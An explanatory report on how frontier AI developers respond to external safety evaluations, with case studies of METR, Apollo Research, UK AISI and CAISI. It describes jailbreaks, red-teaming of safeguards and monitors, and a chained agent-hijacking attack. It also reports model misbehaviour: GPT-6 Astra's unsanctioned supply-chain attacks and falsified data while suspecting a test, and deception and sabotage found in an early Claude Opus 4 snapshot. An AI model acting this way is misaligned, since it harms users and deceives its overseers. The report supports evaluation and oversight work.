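# Uptake of external safety evaluations by AI developers

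## What external evaluations are, and what it means for a developer to use one

In an external evaluation, people outside an AI company test its model, the model's safeguards or the company's safety practices, and report their findings to the company. The companies are developers of frontier models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers also test their own models, but many of the details are confidential, and companies in other industries have a mixed record of assessing themselves. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want outsiders to evaluate developers as well.

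Whether an outside test makes a model safer depends largely on what the developer does next. Uptake is how a finding affects what a developer decides, changes or believes. A finding is a result that an evaluator reports about a model, a safeguard or a practice, and a recommendation is a finding that includes a proposed action. There is no complete count of how many findings developers use, though critics sometimes claim that many go unused, and they may be right. Outsiders have to work from what companies and evaluators choose to publish, as the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* does.

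### Who evaluates, and what they examine

Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Others are non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, or university groups. Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on publicly available information and products. A smaller number involve access the public does not have, such as use of a model before its release or conversations with the engineers who built it.

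External evaluations can serve governments as well as developers. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant both to improve governments' understanding of the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A result that leads a government to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack has served the first purpose even if the developer changes nothing, so low uptake by developers does not by itself mean the evaluation was wasted.

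These evaluators also do not pass or fail models. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as too young to certify that a system is safe. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, still found open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer therefore receives findings as information and decides how much weight to give them.

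Much of the testing is for dangerous capabilities. The tests check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, or could act for long stretches with little human oversight. UK AISI uses automated question sets, tasks in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and probing by human experts. It also runs studies comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

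Evaluators also attack safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and trained refusals meant to keep users from reaching those capabilities. This is called red-teaming, and a method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

Model behaviour is a separate concern because a model can do harm that nobody asked for. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

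Finally, some evaluators examine the company itself: how it protects its models from theft, monitors its own staff's use of them and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues support this wider view, arguing that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

What a test measures probably affects how easily a developer can use the result. A jailbreak comes with a demonstration, which often shows the team that runs the filter what to change. When a test shows that a model scores higher on biology knowledge than its predecessor, somebody still has to judge whether the difference matters and what to do if it does. UK AISI hoped to make such results easier to act on by defining in advance which ones would cross a threshold and what mitigation should follow, though in 2024 it described this as a long-term goal.

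### The path of a finding

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one finding in enough detail to trace most of what happened. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It used that access to learn how the system's parts worked together, and later attacked the released version.

Limited access can prevent findings, because an evaluator cannot report a flaw in something it never saw. UK AISI says that good work requires a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. Developers usually grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues write that these contracts can substantially influence the timing and scope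 of the work. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint (saved version), shortly before its public release. Those tests did not cover what earlier checkpoints had done inside the company.

CAISI's testing found two security vulnerabilities that the team at first thought were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team found that an attacker could combine them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and take over the agent's session in about half of attempts. A team with less time might well have dismissed the vulnerabilities as harmless.

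Evaluators often have little time. UK AISI estimated in 2024 that it could complete light automated tests within a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests with manual work would take one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments several weeks. An evaluator who gets the model a few days before release can therefore run little beyond automated tests, and UK AISI warns against drawing strong claims from those. To save time, UK AISI writes and reviews its tests, and even a draft of its report, before it receives the model.

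CAISI immediately reported the attack to OpenAI, an established partner. Many researchers have no such partner to report to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that people who discover jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to inform the companies, although a company that learns of one can usually fix it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Most of these vendors are not frontier developers, so the percentages are weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI in particular.

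Once a developer receives a report, it needs an internal owner, meaning a person or team with the authority to change whatever is at fault. Without one, the release can go ahead before anyone has decided what to do about the finding. OpenAI does not say who owned the CAISI finding, but it says it fixed the flaws within one business day, which suggests that the report reached the right engineers quickly. During its work with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse, from May to August 2025, the two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI's technical staff took part directly.

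The owner, or someone more senior, then chooses whether to fix the flaw, delay the release, add another safeguard or accept the risk. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen vulnerability reports from UK AISI. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. OpenAI does not say how many reports were in each group, or whether any led to no change.

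Fixes need retesting because a patch can miss its target or block only the exact attack that the evaluator demonstrated. UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, in which UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI's account mentions no retest by CAISI of the two ChatGPT Agent flaws. Evaluators do not always retest fixes. After METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

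Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. OpenAI received a 61-page report from METR and Redwood Research, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive material. Such terms can remove evidence along with confidential details. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a later agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research lets OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. A finding left out of the published version may already have had its full effect inside the company, but outsiders won't be able to count it.

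### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Use is easiest to see when a developer repairs a flaw that an evaluation found, but scholars who study how governments use social science have long held that there are other kinds of use. Carol Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, summarised on AcaWiki, distinguishes seven models of research use. In the problem-solving model, a decision-maker lacks information and research supplies it. Weiss, who had worked extensively with the US government, thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect this as a matter of course. The model requires a well-defined decision, people responsible for making it, and clear findings that reach them while they are still considering the issue and do not conflict with strong political interests.

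Much more often, she argued, research works by "enlightenment," in which ideas and perspectives gradually shape how people think about a subject, and no one can trace a particular policy to a particular study. In her political model, people who have already taken a position use research to argue for it. In her tactical model, an agency deflects criticism by pointing to the research it is funding.

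Later scholars reduced this to three kinds of use. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* credits Weiss with the first version of the typology and Pelz with a notable expansion of it, and takes its definitions from Beyer.

Instrumental use means that a finding leads to a specific action. OpenAI's repair of the flaws that CAISI found is a plain example.

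Conceptual use means that a finding changes how people understand a risk but leads to no immediate action. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credits the two institutes with testing its assumptions and pointing to places where its threat models (its accounts of who might misuse a model, and how) might need more evidence. It names no product change that followed from this. Another case in the same post falls between conceptual and instrumental use. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching that one. This counts as instrumental use because Anthropic acted on the finding, but the change presumably required its engineers to think differently about where the weakness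 lay.

Symbolic use means citing a finding, or the mere fact of an evaluation, to justify a decision already made. Clear examples are hard to find because they depend on motive. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four evaluators would work inside the company, and said that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treated this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. The assessments had produced no results at that point, so any benefit to OpenAI's standing came from the plan to hold them. This is at most a possible case of symbolic use, because OpenAI may still use every result, and keeping a commitment is a legitimate reason to commission a test. A better example would be a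 developer that had already decided on a release and afterwards cited an outside test as its reason for thinking the release safe.

Landry et al., in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, report the criticism that two of these categories, conceptual and symbolic use, are catch-alls, which limits their validity as measures. An alternative is the seven-step ladder that Knott and Wildavsky proposed in 1980, described in *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy. The ladder begins when a decision-maker receives the research, passes through understanding it and referring to it, and ends with implementation and impact. It works rather well for tracking a finding, since it gives some credit to a report that an engineer read and took seriously but never acted on, though it has no step for symbolic use.

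The three kinds of use also differ in how well an outsider can detect them. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing the influence of research on policy, treats instrumental use as direct and conceptual use as indirect, but both as potentially measurable. Symbolic use is difficult to measure because people may not admit to it or even be aware of it. *Looking for interaction*, a study of Dutch local health officials, found that conceptual use was more common among them than the other kinds. Engineers at an AI company may well behave differently, but if they resemble those officials, a count of fixes misses much of what evaluations do.

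### Why uptake is hard to count

Even if one counts only fixes and sets conceptual use aside, the answer depends on the counting rule. In an invented example, an evaluator reports 12 findings that the developer could act on before release. The developer fixes 6 of them, but its engineers had already found 2 of those 6 themselves and were fixing them when the report arrived. The evaluator is able to retest 3 of the fixes and confirms that they work.

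| What one counts | Findings | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| All fixes | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Fixes owed to the evaluator | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Fixes the evaluator verified | 3 of 12 | 25% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The developer can report the 50% by itself. The 33% requires the developer's internal records, because only the developer knows which fixes it had already begun. Even then, it might have made some of the other four fixes a month later without outside help. The evaluator can confirm the 25% by itself, but a low figure may only mean that the evaluator lacked the time or access for more retests.

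The denominator is just as open to choice. If the same evaluator had also reported 8 problems that would take months of retraining to fix, the developer would have fixed 6 of 20 findings, or 30%. The percentage also doesn't account for severity, so a developer that fixes six trivial flaws and leaves one grave one scores higher than a developer that fixes only the grave one.

Real accounts rarely include even these numbers. When NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work, it referred readers to the companies' own posts. Those posts describe examples of successful fixes but don't give the total number of findings the companies received.

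What happened to the remaining 6 findings in the example is harder still to establish. A developer ignores a finding when it receives the report and nobody with the power to act ever considers it. That differs from considering a finding and rejecting it with reasons, which can be entirely sensible. UK AISI, for instance, attacked OpenAI's safeguards with non-public tools and with the system that bans abusive accounts switched off, and OpenAI points out that real attackers would have neither advantage. A developer might reasonably conclude that a flaw which only such a tester could exploit should wait behind others. (The evaluator might reasonably disagree, and written reasons would give it something to dispute.)

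A developer can also use a finding without leaving a public trace. It might quietly change a classifier to avoid advertising the weakness, or drop a planned feature that nobody outside had heard of. In all of these cases, a reader of published documents sees an evaluation and no resulting change. Telling the cases apart would require the developer's own records of who received each finding, what they decided and why.

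## What safety frameworks and system cards show

Outsiders don't have developers' internal records, but they can count what developers publish. A developer releases a system card alongside a model to report which evaluations took place and what safety measures it used. It also publishes a safety framework, which sets out its general commitments on evaluations, including the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. Neither document alone is good evidence of how widely developers use external evaluations.

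### Counting the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the most direct count of external evaluations. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The cards cite 519 evaluations, of which 68% were internal. About 166 were external, or roughly two per card.

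The same few outside evaluators work with multiple developers. Private evaluators often specialize in particular risks, as Brundage and colleagues note, so a developer that wants an outside test of biological risk, for example, has few evaluators to choose from. Funding is also more concentrated than would be expected by chance, and some developers fund evaluators they use.

The 68% figure is a rough measure because it gives every cited evaluation the same weight, whether it is a quick automated benchmark or a month of expert testing. A developer that lists many small internal tests raises its internal share without relying any less on outsiders. The paper also cautions that it can only map what evaluators and funders disclose. The undisclosed part may be large, since *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share details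 of their evaluations privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes.

System cards may also miss work that outsiders do without the developer's help. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial. Counting only the release reports would therefore have given a poor idea of how much outsiders had studied these subjects.

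The larger problem is that a citation doesn't show that anyone used the finding. A card could mention that an evaluator spent a week attacking the model's filters whether the developer then rebuilt the filters or released the model unchanged. The count of 166 outside evaluations is therefore useful for measuring how much outside work reaches the public record, but not how much of it led to changes.

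External safety evaluations are more common than they were two years ago. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but by the spring of 2024 it seemed to have had no special access since. Public information at that time showed only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator a model before release, when Google DeepMind shared one with the UK institute. METR's *Featured Research* lists several partnerships with developers in 2026 alone, including a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and a test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. But Brundage and colleagues still find that few developers take part. Lack of access was the obvious complaint in 2024, but now that some evaluators have access, what developers do with the results matters more.

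### What evaluation reports leave out

To judge whether a developer used a finding well, a reader needs to know how much weight the finding deserved. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined whether evaluation reports contain enough information for this. It scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties, on nine points, giving 2 for comprehensive coverage of a point, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for omission. The scores measured only how thorough the reporting was, so a report could earn a 2 for stating that nobody had reviewed its methods and explaining why.

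| What the report should explain | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the results | 1.30 |
| Scope and goal of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| Procedures | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Independent review, and ways to request corrections | 1.10 |
| Expertise and background of the evaluators | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access to the system, and resources such as time | 0.35 |
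| Selection and payment of the evaluators | 0.15 |

Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access or resources, and 17 had nothing on how the evaluators were selected or paid. No report covered either point comprehensively.

Readers of a system card can't judge whether a developer used an outside team's findings well unless they know how much time and access the team had. Suppose a card reports that the team failed to get past the model's safeguards. The developer had good reason to rely on that result if the team had three weeks and could switch off one safeguard at a time, but relying on it was a mistake if the team had only two days with the public product. The testing conditions can also excuse a developer for setting a finding aside.

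How evaluators are selected and paid is more relevant to symbolic use, since a developer that wants a favourable result to cite could choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Disclosing these arrangements wouldn't show whether a developer had done this, but readers would at least know when to be suspicious.

A lack of know-how doesn't seem to fully explain the gaps. Four Google DeepMind documents in the sample had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, and they include both some of the thinner reports and the most thorough of the 20. The sample ends in February 2025, and reporting may have improved since. The scores don't measure uptake, because none of the nine points covers what the developer did after it received the results.

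Developers also control much of what reaches the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes several arrangements. In one, an evaluator may publish freely its independent work on a released model, but needs the company's approval to publish work done before release under a non-disclosure agreement. In another, the company writes its own summary of the findings and asks the evaluator to check it for accuracy. OpenAI publishes excerpts agreed with the evaluator, but has the final say on what goes into the system card. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator found nothing.

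The timing of publication can also hide uptake. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix flaws before findings are published. This is a reasonable precaution, since an attacker could exploit an unfixed flaw, but the published report may then leave out flaws the developer has already fixed.

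### What the frameworks promise

System cards give a patchy record of external evaluations, and the three safety frameworks quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) do not settle when these evaluations should happen. Anthropic refers to evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate." OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate models "when available and feasible." Google DeepMind incorporates external evaluations into its risk assessments "as appropriate."

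Anthropic's phrase comes from a list of what its Risk Reports must contain. In these reports, which are separate from system cards, the company assesses the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, each report must document the evaluations of the models it covers and their results. This binds Anthropic more on reporting than on testing. If outsiders have evaluated a model as part of the assessment, the company could not easily omit their results from the full report, though it can redact material from the public version. But if it decides that no outside evaluation is appropriate, it can comply without one.

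OpenAI's phrase, from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is somewhat firmer because it states what the company will do if a suitable evaluator is available and the work is feasible. However, OpenAI judges both conditions, and a release date a few days away could make almost any serious test infeasible. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. There it writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts," which allows it to consult outsiders but does not commit it to doing so.

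Google DeepMind's wording allows for external evaluations in its risk assessments but leaves the company to decide when to include them. None of the phrases requires a developer to change anything in response to an evaluation's results.

Some of this discretion is reasonable, because evaluators are scarce and requiring an outside test of every model might produce many hurried tests of little value. But it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to do what it considers appropriate. This matters in California, which can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is firmer. Signatories are to "ensure that adequately qualified independent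 external evaluators conduct model evaluations." OpenAI's newer framework also serves as its public summary for that code, but a summary needn't repeat every duty, so the word "may" doesn't prove that OpenAI does less than the code asks.

Stelling and colleagues found similar vagueness across the industry. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall can't be blamed on the novelty of the technology. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%.

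All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and their thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable." An evaluator can't show that a model has exceeded an unspecified limit. Most companies also attach phrases such as "may consider" to major steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. Even an alarming finding may therefore have no defined consequence, and nobody may be obliged to respond to it.

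These scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents. A developer with a vague framework could still fix every flaw that an evaluator reports, but if it didn't fix one, outsiders would find it difficult to argue that it should have. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about the 2025 document. It judged the new version better organised than the old one, but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards didn't specify how much assurance OpenAI would require.

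Several of the frameworks have also changed since Stelling and colleagues scored them in December 2025, so the scores may not apply to the current versions. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and issued four further versions by July. OpenAI added its governance framework in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The rewrite may remove the phrase "when available and feasible".

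Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to mitigations that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Evidence that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore trigger a firm obligation. The current policy separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. An outside finding about a threshold now has less automatic effect, although the company still promises some specific protections, such as filters against weapons-related misuse.

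The revisions also gave outsiders a more formal role. According to Anthropic's change log, version 3.2, from April 2026, allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the reviewers.

### Where an outside result enters a release decision

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks describe how each company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Readers can use them to trace how an external evaluation result is officially meant to enter that decision, but not to see how much it influences the decision in practice.

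Internal experts at Anthropic draft the Risk Report, and this is the first stage at which an outside evaluation can affect the analysis. The company then collects comments from its own staff and "usually" from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, receive the draft with the internal comments and any available external ones. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment, then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust. The policy does not require them to send the external comments. Anthropic may well do so anyway, but the rules allow for an outsider's objection never to be shown to the board or the Trust.

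The policy also provides for a fuller external review, in which an outside organisation reads a minimally redacted report and publishes its assessment. Reviewers can disagree with the company in public, criticise its redactions and recommend ways to reduce risk. Apart from a request by the Trust, Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
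- The public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk.

A heavily redacted report doesn't qualify if the model is just short of the first threshold, and a report on a more powerful model doesn't qualify if Anthropic publishes nearly all of it.

External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports will often come too late to affect the decision it examines. Anthropic must send each report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive will normally have approved the report. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it publishes a separate analysis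 of that model's risks, but external review is mandatory only for the Risk Reports.

On 8 May 2026, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The review might have influenced later reports or models, and METR may have made some of its points privately beforehand. Readers would need Anthropic's response to find out. Anthropic's policy requires each new Risk Report to look back at the previous one, covering changes in safety measures, certain decisions about internal use of models, and missed goals. It doesn't require a response to reviewers' recommendations, although the look back would be an obvious place for one.

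OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, which indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. To decide whether it has, the company makes a "holistic judgment" that also considers other evidence, including red-teaming by human experts and "resource-intensive third party evaluations." If the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further mitigations. An outside finding can therefore block a release only if it leads OpenAI to judge the risk too high. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, drawing on its internal Safety Advisory Group and on external experts "as available and appropriate."

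One would expect that written justification to show how an outside result affected the company's decision. Suppose an evaluator found two ways past a filter. A useful entry would record that OpenAI closed one, left the other open because an attacker would need months of preparation, and released the model on that basis. Readers could then see that the company had considered both findings and acted on one. An entry recording only that external experts had tested the filter would not show whether the company had read their report closely, or at all.

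Charnock and colleagues propose a more systematic remedy for evaluations inside companies. The evaluator's public report would list any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. In response, the developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, then give regular progress updates. The proposal does not require evaluators to work inside the company, so developers could do the same for ordinary tests before release.

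## What developers did with particular findings

Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show more than a safety framework can about how a company behaves when an evaluator brings it bad news. In each case, the evaluator, the developer or both published an account of what happened. Some of these accounts were checked more thoroughly than others. A developer's claim to have fixed a flaw is verified only once an outsider has tested or examined the fix.

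### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards to copies that people already have. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to see whether a malicious user could push it to the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework for biological and chemical risks or for cyberattacks.

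Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), this is why the company asked outside groups to review its methods and results instead.

METR was one of these groups. Its staff read a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on an older model, and then met OpenAI's researchers. METR (2025) reports making 17 recommendations, 6 of which it marked as highly urgent. OpenAI received this advice before running its experiments on gpt-oss, when it could still change them.

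OpenAI says that it adopted 9 of the 17, which means that it declined 8. METR's own tally adds up to 8 adopted.

| Type of recommendation | Adopted, highly urgent | Adopted, other |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to draw out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

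The two counts may differ because METR considers the sixth urgent recommendation only partly addressed. By METR's tally, OpenAI adopted most of the recommendations METR considered urgent and about a quarter of the rest. That is better than the overall rate of about half suggests, since a developer with limited time should start with the urgent items.

Two of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test about errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so METR thought the ProtocolQA score could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected problems that had inflated the scores, reran every model and added similar material to its worst-case training.

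METR sometimes gave full credit for partial compliance. For example, it asked for plots of how biology and cybersecurity results change as a model uses more computing power to answer. OpenAI supplied them for only one evaluation, but METR counted the request as met.

OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, which was to give clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process." When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them.

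OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the other recommendations and recorded them in the model card it published with gpt-oss. METR's summary doesn't repeat the reasons. OpenAI may have declined one recommendation, a low-priority safeguard, because safeguards were out of scope. An early version of its guidelines for reviewers covered them, but the final version didn't.

The guidelines probably also raised the adoption rate, because OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out anything that needed months of work. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights, though its review could improve the evidence for that decision.

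METR checked the outcome by reading OpenAI's published paper, which is better than taking the company's word, though METR didn't rerun the experiments. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The reference concerned the recommendation on criteria, which is the main point still in dispute. METR says that its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some of the evidence on that point.

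### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic contracted Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage, and Apollo advised the company not to deploy that snapshot. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card, as Fortune (2025) reported two days after the model's release on 22 May 2025.

Anthropic released a later version of the model. In the system card, it wrote that Apollo's findings largely matched its own observations of the earlier snapshot and that it had improved the training to reduce the problem. Anthropic based its claim that the released model was much less deceptive on internal tests, and Apollo did not test that version.

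Anthropic never released the snapshot that Apollo had advised against deploying, but it probably hadn't planned to release such an early version anyway. Whether the warning affected the training matters more. If Anthropic's staff had already seen the same behaviour, they might have made the same changes without Apollo. But an outside group's explicit advice not to deploy is harder to play down than a colleague's worry.

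METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR later asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots, what the company had done about it, and what effect that had. The persona may or may not have been the problem that Apollo found. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, but its review came five months after the release, and it examined Anthropic's evidence without repeating Apollo's tests.

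Testing an early snapshot gives the developer time to retrain the model, but the evaluator can't confirm how the finished product behaves. In 2026, Apollo instead tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo warned that low rates like this weren't substantial evidence in either direction, because the time was short and the model often showed in its reasoning that it suspected a test. A developer that wanted both time to retrain and findings about the finished product could have the same evaluator test an early snapshot and then the version it plans to release.

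### Government tests of OpenAI's products in 2025

OpenAI made the quickest repair in the five cases, fixing the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in one day. CAISI attacked the product in July 2025, after its release, so any delay would have left customers exposed.

The type of flaw also helps to explain the speed. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for every customer with one change, and a one-day repair can't have involved much retraining. It could not have repaired gpt-oss this way after release, because it doesn't control the copies, and Anthropic's response to Apollo required changes to training. One business day is therefore a poor standard for how quickly developers should address findings in general.

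OpenAI gives this figure only for the two flaws CAISI found. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in repeated rounds, which was a form of verification, though the published accounts don't show which of its dozen or more reports led to a fix that survived a second attack. Nothing comparable is public for the CAISI repairs.

OpenAI and UK AISI chose what to include in their own accounts. OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI published an account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic the next day. OpenAI presented its account as a set of examples of collaboration producing real improvements in security, so it picked them because they had gone well. It also called the CAISI exercise a preliminary step into a new kind of testing, and a company may give a first exercise more attention than later ones.

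### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work with Anthropic is more useful than a single test for judging whether a developer learns from criticism over time, because METR published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic uses the risk reports to argue that the risk from its models is low, so METR's criticisms tend to change an argument or the evidence for it. The models in the first three reviews were already in public use.

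METR's October 2025 review covered Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes the pilot as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic published the review alongside the report.

METR commented on drafts of Anthropic's report, so Anthropic could respond before publication. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 problems, 6 of them significant. The published review lists 12, including 3 significant ones. Some of the 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original problems are no longer listed. METR says that the published report addresses many of these and that Anthropic resolved others in conversation or in writing.

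Anthropic changed its public report in at least one respect after METR recommended that it summarise some redacted evidence on how much more capable its newer models were than their predecessors. In the final version, Anthropic stated that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, along with some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. This uptake is verified, since METR read both the draft and the final text, but the change improved Anthropic's case for the model's safety and did not alter the model.

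In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 11 February and another on 3 March, and published a review of each. METR asks readers to rely on the review of the earlier version, because that review assesses what Anthropic originally sent (METR 2026). Since both reviews are published, a company can't remove a criticism from the record by correcting its text, and readers can compare the reviews to see what changed.

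Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about this report. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), several of the answers affect METR's assessment:

- METR had a significant concern about how Anthropic checked whether its training tasks reward power-seeking. It downgraded the concern to a minor one after Anthropic shared more results. Anthropic's automated scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people had done a basic check of those.
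- METR withdrew a complaint about an unexplained drop in the model's refusals to help with AI safety research after Anthropic explained the cause.
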